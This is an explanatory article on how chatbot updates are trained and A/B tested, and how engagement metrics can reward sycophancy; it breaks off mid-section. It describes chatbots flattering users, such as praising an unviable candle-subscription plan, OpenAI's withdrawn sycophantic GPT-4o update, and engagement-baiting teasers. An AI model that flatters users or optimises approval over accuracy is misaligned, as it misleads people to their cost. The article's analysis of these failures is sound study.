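# A/B testing of chatbot updates: engagement, usefulness and sycophancy

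## How a chatbot update is trained, tested and released

Companies that run consumer chatbots regularly replace the language model behind them, often without changing its name. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A company can help decide whether a new version is better than the old one by running an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to one of the two versions and compares how the two groups behave. Users' behaviour in such a test depends partly on which answers they like, and people sometimes like answers that are bad for them.

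### Sycophancy, engagement and usefulness

Suppose a woman pastes a business plan into a chatbot and asks for an opinion. She wants to leave her job and put $40,000 of savings into a monthly candle subscription. She will charge $20 a box and spend $11 of that on candles and $7 on postage. She expects 2,000 subscribers by the sixth month and has budgeted nothing for advertising.

One possible answer calls the plan bold and carefully thought out, praises her courage and offers help with a name and a launch date. Another begins by calculating that she keeps $2 a box, so even 2,000 subscribers would bring in only $4,000 a month to cover rent, advertising and her living expenses. It then suggests that she sell fifty boxes at a higher price before she resigns.

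The first answer is sycophantic. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear (agreement, praise, validation) at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If the plan had been sound, the same praise would have been correct, and so not sycophantic. Sycophancy does not always sound cheerful. OpenAI's account of its own sycophantic model lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattery. If the woman had arrived convinced that a good plan was hopeless, a gloomy answer that agreed with her would also have been sycophantic.

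Warmth and politeness are different from sycophancy. The second answer could open with kind words about her candles, and she would still keep $2 a box. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for January 2026 say that users can adjust warmth in a settings menu. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, called the faulty answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", and the fault was that they were disingenuous.

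One way to test a chatbot for sycophancy is to keep the question fixed and change what the user seems to want. The chatbot may adjust its tone, but its verdict should stay the same. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it replied, "I agree with part of that". When the journalist claimed the opposite in a fresh conversation, it replied, "Broadly, yes". This is weak evidence, since it's a single trial and the two claims may not be equally well supported, but the method is sound. OpenAI has a similar rule in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that, under the October 2026 version, a user may ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not infer that wish merely from what the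 user would like to hear. Under an earlier version, which The Decoder covered, the model was meant to be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

Engagement is how much people use a chatbot, measured by how often they return, how long they stay and how many messages they send. The flattering answer might well raise it, since choosing a name and a launch date makes for a long and pleasant conversation, while a woman who has just learned that she earns $2 a box may close the window to work out her finances. The less flattering answer could also raise engagement if the trial sale works out and she comes back for more advice. Some engagement isn't useful to the user. In March 2026 OpenAI updated a model to cut "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", which encourages people to send another message but adds nothing to the answer.

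Usefulness is how well an answer serves the user's own aims, judged by its results or on reflection, and not only by how it feels at the time. It is much harder to measure than engagement, because the company can record a click immediately but rarely learns how its answers turned out for the user. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also says that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This assumes that people return because the chatbot helps them, but they may also return because it flatters them, and a count of visits can't separate the two.

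### Post-training

Engineers first train a very large neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. OpenAI described its own post-training as two steps.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Engineers collect examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and adjust the model until it produces similar ones. If those examples lean towards praise, the model can learn to do the same at this stage, before any user has rated its responses.

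Reinforcement learning comes next. The model generates responses to a prompt, and each response gets a score from one or more reward signals. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats over many prompts. This step doesn't require correct answers to show the model. Any behavior that raises the score becomes more frequent, including behavior the developers didn't anticipate when they chose the score.

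OpenAI combines several signals. It listed the questions behind them: are the answers correct, are they helpful, do they follow the Model Spec, are they safe, do users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model that comes out. The simplest way to write such a combination is a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k r_k(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, each $r_i$ a reward signal and each $w_i$ its weight. OpenAI's account gives neither a formula nor weights, so the following numbers are invented. Let the flattering answer to the candle plan score 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for user approval, and the useful one 0.9 and 0.5. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the useful answer wins by 0.82 to 0.34. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7 it loses, by 0.62 to 0.69. The order flips once the weight on accuracy falls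 below about 0.36. Neither answer has changed, and neither has anyone's opinion of them. A team can cause this flip without touching the accuracy signal, just by adding new signals beside it until its share of the total is too small.

User approval poses a practical problem as a reward signal. People click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers that they have read, whereas reinforcement learning produces masses of new answers that no user will ever see. A reward model can fill the gap. It is a second model, which engineers train on past reactions or choices to predict how people would react to a new answer. The usual training data are pairs of answers, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

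$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of two points to 88%. Training fits $r$ to the choices people made, and reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards answers with a high $r$. Two errors can creep in: people may prefer the worse answer, and the reward model may mispredict what they prefer.

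OpenAI said it added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the April 2025 GPT-4o update. It did not say whether a reward model turned these ratings into scores. A reward signal can also discourage flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores in training.

### The checks before release

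A candidate is a trained version of a model that a company is considering for release. At OpenAI, a candidate typically combines many small changes to training that the company has first tested one by one. In May 2025, OpenAI described the checks a candidate goes through.

Offline evaluations are tests on fixed prompts, run before any user sees the model. OpenAI's tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the results as a proxy for how useful the model would be. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they only cover what somebody thought to include, and a high score in mathematics doesn't show how the model will respond to a user's business idea.

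OpenAI's in-house experts also spend a good deal of time talking to each candidate, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well, and they look for problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. For example, a tester could paste in the candle plan and be bothered by the reply. These sessions produce the judgement of a few people, which is hard to weigh against numerical results.

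Safety evaluations can block a release. In May 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. Potentially frontier models are also tested for whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they undergo red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. The candle seller means no harm and is in no danger, so these evaluations would not have flagged a flattering answer to her.

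A candidate goes into a small A/B test only if it has passed the safety checks and looks like an improvement. OpenAI looked at three kinds of aggregate data: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons (a user sees two answers and picks one), and usage patterns, which it did not define further. The test is valuable because ordinary users bring their own problems to the candidate. But all three measures record how users react, not whether the answer was right or what happened to the person who followed it. The April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days for sycophancy, had done well at this stage.

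### How later accounts differ

OpenAI's later documents still describe both offline tests and live experiments, but the company now measures more in both. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI measured how often the model was sycophantic in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. It was now using the experiments to assess the answers themselves as well as how people reacted to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a similar review during "online experimentation" that looked for bad responses on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

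Live and offline results can disagree. OpenAI reported in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that one new model did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in deliberately difficult simulated conversations, while the live experiment showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disparity.

Offline testing has moved closer to real use. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. The method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is a bigger change. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes the old model's last answer, has the candidate model write a new one and counts how often the new answers contain misbehaviour. For the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked, the predicted rate typically differed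 from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5. The method falls between an offline evaluation and an A/B test because the conversations are real but no user reads the new answer, so it produces no approval data. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to its other checks. The announcement does not name sycophancy among the tracked behaviours.

Outsiders learn much more about the offline stage than about the live one. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.5 system card that the results in such cards come from offline evaluations unless it states otherwise.

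Companies that build on another company's model can follow a shorter version of the same sequence. WHOOP, which makes fitness trackers and uses OpenAI's models, put GPT-5.1 through its own evaluations and an A/B test, then raised the model's share of traffic from 10% to 100%. This evidence does not show that Anthropic, Google or other developers of chatbot models test in the same order or give users' reactions the same weight.

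### Two routes for users' approval

Companies can use users' approval in two ways. During training, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices and other reactions can feed into the reward, and reinforcement learning then changes the model to get more approval. After training, the company can show the candidate model to some users and decide whether to release it based on how they respond. This second use affects which model people get but doesn't change the model itself.

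A single round of selection can't produce a model more sycophantic than the most sycophantic candidate, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. It makes new behaviour more likely step by step and can carry a model well outside the range where it began. To see how much selection can do, suppose a company tests several candidates and keeps the one users like best. If approval is normally distributed among the candidates, the winner will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two candidates and 1.54 with ten. If approval and sycophancy also correlate at 0.3 across candidates (an invented figure), picking the favourite raises sycophancy by an average of about 0.17 standard deviations with two candidates and 0.46 with ten. These increases can add up over many updates if each round of candidates starts from the last winner.

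Examples of pure selection are easy to find. WHOOP chose between finished models. According to OpenAI's release notes, in January 2026 the company shortened the default time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem before it answers, after observing that users prefer faster responses. That changed a setting and required no new training. GPT-5 also combined selection with training in its router, which decides which model handles a message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users' preference rates and measured correctness, so user approval both trained the router and helped select among the models behind it.

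In Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír* (2026), the AI specialist Enrique Cortés-Rello argued that sycophancy comes from the training text, because people like to please and write accordingly. He also argued that there is no evidence that companies designed their models to keep users hooked. He may be right about the origin, but a company that picks the best-liked candidate can still preserve sycophancy that it never set out to create.

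When a company uses the same data to train a model and to test it, the A/B test loses much of its value as a check. OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward signal in the April 2025 update and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to get them from test users too, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. Removing the ratings from training would restore some of the test's independence, but the company would still be choosing the model that people liked at the time.

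## What an A/B test between two models can and cannot show

An A/B test assigns users to one of two models at random. Lonely users and busy ones have the same chance of landing in either group, so in large groups such differences nearly cancel out. Any remaining gap in behaviour comes from the model or from chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large a gap chance alone would be likely to produce. If a company instead offered a new model to anyone who wanted to try it, and the people who accepted used the chatbot more than everyone else, the company would learn very little, because people who volunteer for new software were probably heavy users already.

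Companies often report the result as lift, the percentage by which a measure is higher in the group with the new model than in the group with the old one. If 50% of the old model's users return on a given day and 50.5% of the new model's users do, the rate has risen by half a percentage point and the lift is 1%. It helps to check which figure a company is quoting, because a 20% lift in a rare event can be a rise of only a hundredth of a percentage point.

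Random assignment gives strong evidence about cause, and companies need it because their own guesses are poor. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) drew on thousands of tests at Microsoft, many on its search engine Bing. They report that only a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. They also warn that clicks can be miscounted. In one test, people seemed to click more after a change that made the page slightly slower. Some browsers cancel the message that records a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of those messages time to arrive.

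### How many users a test needs

Luck matters less as the groups grow, but it shrinks slowly. If a fraction $p$ of users return each day and each group contains $n$ users, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance alone is the standard error,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and 160,000 users in each group, the standard error is about 0.18 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, so a company that measures a rise of 0.5 points gets an interval from about 0.15 to 0.85 points. This interval excludes zero, so by convention the result is statistically significant. If the company ran the same test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true difference.

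Power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. A common target is 80%. To reach it, the true difference $\delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to pass the threshold for significance, and another 0.84 so that bad luck pulls the measured difference back below the threshold only one time in five. Solving for $n$ gives

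$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

The company needs $16 \times 0.25 / 0.005^2$, or 160,000 users per group, to detect a rise from 50% to 50.5%, and four times as many to detect a rise half as large. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, also work out the smallest measured difference that counts as significant, which is easy to confuse with $\delta$. In this example $\delta$ is 0.5 points, but any measured difference above about 0.35 points would be significant.

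### A rare harm in the same test

A test large enough to detect a change in return visits can be much too small to detect rare harms. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The following calculation uses that figure as an illustration. The figure does not measure how many people the chatbot has harmed, and OpenAI warned that it might change materially as the company's methods improve.

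A group of 160,000 users would contain about 112 such people. If the candidate raised the rate by 20%, its group would contain about 134, or 22 more. But chance alone typically produces a gap of 15 or 16 between groups of this size, so a difference of 22 is not significant. Even if the company counted every case correctly, it would detect the rise in only about 30% of such tests. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Among that many people, the same rise would mean about 112,000 more showing signs of a crisis in a given week.

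*Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2016) gives the general rule that the required sample grows with the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, this square equals $(1-p)/p$. It is 1 for something that half of users do and about 1,430 for something that happens to 0.07% of them. Detecting a 1% lift in the rare outcome would take about 228 million users per group, compared with the 160,000 needed for return visits. Detecting a 20% lift would take about 570,000.

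OpenAI has enough users for a test of that size, though it described its A/B tests as small. The cases also have to be counted, and OpenAI noted that any detector sensitive enough to catch a useful share of them will raise some false alarms. A detector that caught every real case but also flagged one unaffected user in a thousand would add about 160 false alarms to each group and reduce the chance of detecting the 20% rise from about 30% to about 15%. Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI also runs offline evaluations, besides measuring real use, on conversations it selects as likely to produce a bad answer.

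### What an average leaves out

Different changes in behavior could produce the half-point rise in daily returns. Every user might become slightly more likely to return. Or 99% of users might behave as before, while the other 1% go from returning every second day to returning every day. That 1% could be people who have found something useful or people who are struggling to stop, and the company would see the same average either way.

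An average can also barely change when a small group is harmed. If every user with signs of psychosis or mania abandoned the chatbot, the daily return rate would fall by about 0.035 points, a tenth of the margin of error in the example. Analysts can split the results into subgroups, but only by characteristics the company has recorded, and each subgroup has fewer users and therefore less statistical power.

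Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a different weakness. The test assigns users to models at random, but users choose whether to rate an answer. Suppose 1,000 answers from the old model get 20 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, while 1,000 answers from the candidate get 30 and 10. The share of ratings that are positive rises from 67% to 75%, but the number of thumbs-down is unchanged and 960 of the candidate's answers have no rating. The candidate may have pleased more people, or it may have made pleased users more likely to click, and warm compliments in its answers could have either effect.

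The people who give feedback may also differ from those who don't. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, mentions that some users who formed a relationship with the bot volunteered corrections and thanks. People who complain in public aren't a random sample either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, ChatGPT's most vocal users hated a model that the users in the A/B test had liked.

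A test can also end too early to show an update's long-term effects. Kohavi and colleagues treat a week as the minimum length, since behaviour varies with the day of the week. The candle seller from the earlier example expects 2,000 subscribers by the sixth month. A test lasting a few weeks would capture her enthusiasm but end long before she ran out of money. *Evaluating for the long term* cites several methods for inferring long-term effects from short experiments, but they still need an early measure connected to the later outcome.

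Critics of short tests often point to novelty effects, in which people use something more because it is new. These effects can exaggerate a result but seem rarely to reverse it. When Microsoft made a link to its Hotmail service open in a new tab, users clicked it more at first, probably because they were surprised and tried it again. The long-term effect was smaller but still positive. Kohavi and colleagues found that most apparent trends in the first days of a test were noise, and they couldn't find a single experiment in which novelty or slow adjustment had turned a significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. Their evidence comes from websites, though, and a chatbot test of a few weeks would not show whether a taste for flattery fades in a month or turns into dependence over a year.

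Some effects reach people outside the group that the company is measuring. Search engines rank pages partly by earlier clicks, so one user's assignment to a test group can change the results that later users see, which *Measuring service level learning effects in search via query randomized experiments* calls "spillover". Similarly, if a chatbot company trains its next model on ratings from a test, the test users' ratings can affect the responses everyone else gets. Some effects also reach people who never use the chatbot. If a model encourages an angry man to send his sister a cruel message, the company may record that he came back the next day, but it will not record how she felt.

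An A/B test cannot show a change in an outcome that nobody records, however large the sample. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that during the updates of early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it had no measure of distress to compare between models.

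### When worse results raise the numbers

Even an accurately recorded outcome can mean the opposite of what it seems to mean. A fault in a Bing experiment once gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft used both measures to judge Bing's progress. Kohavi and colleagues explain that users searched again because the first results were poor, and clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements had become more relevant by comparison.

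To see how to read such a result, they split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

$$\text{queries per month} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. In an A/B test, the experimenters fix the number of users, so they can learn only from sessions per user and queries per session. Kohavi and colleagues wanted sessions per user to rise, since "satisfied users will come more". They wanted queries per session to fall, as long as people were finding what they wanted and not giving up.

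Suppose someone visits a search engine ten times a month and makes two searches per visit, or 20 in total. Then a fault makes them need three searches per visit and discourages them from visiting, so they come only eight times. Their searches rise by 20%, to 24, even though they are getting worse results and coming back less often.

The number of messages in a chatbot conversation is just as ambiguous. Someone may send six messages because the conversation is going well, or because the first five answers missed the point. Harry Shum, who ran research and development at Bing, wrote in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that no measure of user satisfaction is perfect, so engineers use substitutes. Once their systems are powerful enough, he added, the choice of substitute strongly affects the results people get.

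The Bing fault differs from sycophancy because Bing's users could see that the results were bad and could in time have moved to a competitor. A user who is told that her business plan is bold and carefully thought out has no such reason to leave.

### Long conversations and frequent visits

Visits and conversation length are both forms of engagement, but a model that raises one may lower the other. Microsoft ran the chatbot Zo from 2016 to 2019, mainly to entertain people and to learn what engaged them. Brinkman and Grudin examined the complete logs of 2,000 of Zo's roughly one million users. They measured each person's number of sessions and average number of exchanges per session, where an exchange is one user message and one reply.

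The 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, while the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. If the chatbot causes this pattern, a company that selects models by conversation length could end up with a different model from one that selects by return visits, although both would say they were improving engagement.

Brinkman and Grudin point out that their data are correlational, so they can't tell whether long conversations discourage people from returning. Part of the pattern may be an effect of averaging. Someone who talked to Zo once, for three hours, has a very high average session length, while someone who came fifty times would need dozens of sessions that long to match it. Ranking people by their average therefore tends to pick out those with few visits, even if length and frequency are unrelated. Zo also remembered almost nothing between sessions,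 so someone who had confided in it one day would have to start over the next. A chatbot with a better memory might not lose those people.

The trade-off also disappears when users are grouped by what they wanted from Zo, as judges inferred from the logs. People looking for friendship averaged 12.2 sessions and 22.8 exchanges per session, and those who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 10.2 sessions and 40.4 exchanges. People who came mainly for its games and tools averaged 3.3 sessions and 7.5 exchanges. The friendship and girlfriend groups made up only about 7% of the users who stayed beyond a brief trial, but a company could raise its overall averages a good deal by appealing to people like them.

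### A model of users who do more than they want

People's choices don't always show what they want. Economists use the term revealed preference for the assumption that they do, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what happens when it fails. They start with a party guest who keeps eating potato chips while hoping that the host will take the bowl away. A host who judges what the guest wants by how fast the chips disappear will refill the bowl.

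Kleinberg and colleagues model a feed of posts or videos, and they divide the user into a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value $v$ from each item for as long as it is interested. For each item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. After each item, the reflective self wants to go on with probability $q$ and has had enough with probability $1-q$. The impulsive self cares only about the item on the screen. With probability $p$ the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The model's term for $p$ is "moreishness".

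A visit then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v-W$ from each. Once that interest has run out, the user stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps going. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and brings nothing. The expected length of a visit, $T$, and its expected net benefit, $S$, are therefore

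$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if $S$ would be negative. The platform can observe $T$ but not $S$. The table uses invented values, with $W = 1$ throughout.

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | $v$ | Items per visit ($T$) | Net benefit ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
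| Stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.833 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Slower to get to the point | 0 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 8 | 4 |
| As hard to put down as users will tolerate | 0.833 | 0.80 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Making content stay interesting for longer and making it harder to put down can both lengthen the visit from five items to six, but the first leaves the user better off and the second leaves them worse off. A platform that looks only at the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, visits lengthen until the user gets no net benefit. If it goes any further, the user quits, and the platform can't see why because engagement had risen with every earlier change.

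Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general condition that must hold when engagement and user welfare diverge. Suppose the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the best content available, and the best content is strictly less engaging. Then the more engaging content must either have a higher $p$, which makes it harder to put down, or have a higher $q$ and a lower $v$, which means it takes longer to deliver less value. The second case requires no weakness of will. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would have been enough.

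They also show when maximising engagement is reasonable. If $p$ is never above a small number $\alpha$, and the value per item always lies within $\beta$ of some common value $v_0$, then the user loses at most

$$2\beta\,T^* + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $T^*$ is the length of a visit with the best content for the user. As $\alpha$ and $\beta$ approach zero, so does the loss. A platform whose content is never very moreish, and roughly equal in value, can therefore use engagement as a guide. But it has to know that its content is like this, and the length of visits won't tell it.

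The model fits some chatbot behaviour quite well. An answer that ends with a teaser raises $p$, and an answer that spreads one useful fact over four messages raises $q$ and lowers $v$. Flattery fits less well, because the model assumes that the reflective self correctly estimates what a visit is worth. Suppose the candle seller thinks each exchange is worth 2, but bad advice makes it worth only 0.5. Over five exchanges she expects a net benefit of 5 but suffers a net loss of 2.5. In the original model she would stay away, but here she keeps coming back because she doesn't know she is losing anything.

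### Do return visits show usefulness?

OpenAI makes the best case for using return visits as a measure of usefulness. It concedes that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, but argues that people come back to what is useful. Someone who returns next week has had time to try the advice, notice whether it worked and look at the alternatives. OpenAI also argues that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term. That would give the company and its users the same goal.

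Independent work supports this. Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judged its experiments because queries and revenue had misled them. They also found that bad experiences have lasting effects. One group of Bing users had still not fully recovered three months after a bug gave them a very bad experience. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, when content becomes harder to put down, fewer people choose to visit but those who do stay longer, so measuring only the length of visits would miss the decline in visitors.

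Changes in return visits are hard to detect because they are usually tiny. Kohavi's *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* describes the effects of thousands of Bing experiments on sessions per user as a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. Even if the standard deviation of sessions per user were no larger than the mean, detecting a 0.25% lift would take about 2.6 million users per group. Running the test longer may not help, because the gap between frequent and occasional visitors widens over time. At Bing, the confidence interval for this measure barely narrowed over a month. A company with a smaller test may see no difference in return visits between two models and choose between them using thumbs ratings.

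The argument also relies on users noticing when an answer was bad. Bing's users could, and so can a programmer whose code crashes, usually within minutes. But sycophantic answers often concern things that are hard to check, such as whether a plan is sound or who was right in a dispute, and the user may never learn what would have happened with better advice. In those cases a return visit mostly shows that the user *thought* the answer was good, which a thumbs-up would also have shown.

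People also return to a chatbot for reasons other than usefulness. Zo's most frequent visitors wanted a friend, and the people who came for its games and tools returned much less. Companionship can be worth having, so this doesn't prove that the frequent visitors were wasting their time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in research by OpenAI and MIT, which included a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but the finding is still a reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit.

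The most direct evidence against the argument comes from OpenAI. By April 2025 the company treated the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as an important measure. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI then released and soon withdrew for sycophancy. This case shows that return visits can rise for a model that its own maker considers too flattering to keep, though one case can't show how often return visits are misleading.

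OpenAI has since said that it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. Measuring over a longer period would help detect advice that fails quickly. But the candle seller could open the chatbot every day for five months, grateful for its encouragement, before she has any subscriber figures to compare with her plan.

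## Live experiments that Chai and Meta published

Companies rarely publish the A/B tests they run on chatbots. Two papers describe such tests in detail, both on chatbots made for companionship and entertainment. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) follows fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both teams set out to raise engagement and succeeded.

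### How Chai chose its answers

Chai's chatbot ran on GPT-J 6B, an open model with six billion parameters. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained much smaller reward models to predict which answers would keep a user interested, with labels from ordinary use, which is far cheaper than paying annotators. One reward model predicted whether the user would reply, another whether the user would accept the answer or press a button to regenerate it, and others how many stars the user would give it.

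Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four answers, and the user saw only the one for which the reward model predicted the highest score. This method, called best-of-N selection, doesn't alter the chatbot itself. It falls between training a model on approval and choosing a finished model by approval. The chatbot can only give answers it might have given anyway, but selecting one at every message can change a conversation a great deal.

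If the scores of the drafts follow a normal distribution, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of sixteen 1.77. Chai's gains in conversation length grew roughly in proportion to these figures. Going from four drafts to eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and going from four to sixteen lengthened them by 13.6%. Chai stayed with four because extra drafts use more computing time and slow answers discourage users. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

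Irvine and colleagues compared a chatbot using each reward model with the same chatbot without one. A first test usually measured conversation length over twelve hours. If a reward model beat the previous best, they ran a longer test in which each group of at least 10,000 new users kept one version for thirty days. That test measured retention, the share of users still using a product after a given time.

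### Conversation length against retention

One of the thirty-day tests compared three reward models with no reward model at all. Irvine and colleagues report these lifts:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not regenerate the answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| reply and not regenerate | +16.8% | +30.3% |

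Among the three Chai reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first model and the other two is probably real, but the gap between the second and third may be due to chance.

Brinkman and Grudin saw a similar conflict among Zo's users but couldn't tell what caused it. Chai assigned its users at random, so the reward models caused the differences in this test. A likely explanation is that a user who regenerates an answer has rejected that answer, while a user who replies may be enjoying the conversation or correcting a mistake.

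Star ratings were less useful for lengthening conversations. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the answers they rated, so the ratings carried little information. A reward model that predicted whether an answer would get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. One that predicted whether an answer would get at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, so avoiding bad answers seems to have mattered more than finding the best-liked ones.

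The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and a rise in retention of more than 30%. The largest increase in length in the body is 54%, from a test that also switched to a different chatbot. The reward model that raised retention by 30% made conversations only 16.8% longer. Some results still have an "X" in place of a number, so the paper looks like an unfinished draft. It also gives changes in retention only as percentage increases, without the underlying rates.

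The measure of conversation length excludes the longest conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, while about one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A few conversations that long can dominate an average, so Irvine and colleagues counted only those of up to 100 messages. But if a better-liked chatbot stretched someone's conversation from 90 messages to 900, it would no longer be counted, and very long conversations are an obvious place to look for dependence.

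### Meta's development cycle

Meta lets people create AI characters and share them. Nie and colleagues developed seven versions of the model behind these characters before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards, the last in March 2025. They developed all eight post-launch versions through the same cycle.

The cycle starts with conversations between users and the current version. Filters remove private and unsafe material as well as near-duplicates, and no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations. Annotators then compare possible answers to the same message and choose the more engaging one. A reward model learns to predict their choices. Other reward models predict whether users will, for example, reply within ten minutes or click thumbs-up.

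Next, existing models write several answers to real messages, and the reward model picks the best. If that answer scores high enough, Meta uses it as an example for supervised fine-tuning, so the new model learns to write that way. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers still more likely. Chai used the same kind of selection, but only to choose which answer to send to the user.

The candidate then goes through offline evaluations and a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Once Meta releases it, users' conversations with it supply the data for the next cycle.

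Approval enters this cycle by both routes: the training rewards engaging answers, and the A/B test selects engaging models.

### Breadth and depth

Meta judged its A/B tests by two measures. Breadth is the share of days on which the average user in a group engaged with the product, counting those who never did. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all. For a group of $n$ users over $D$ days,

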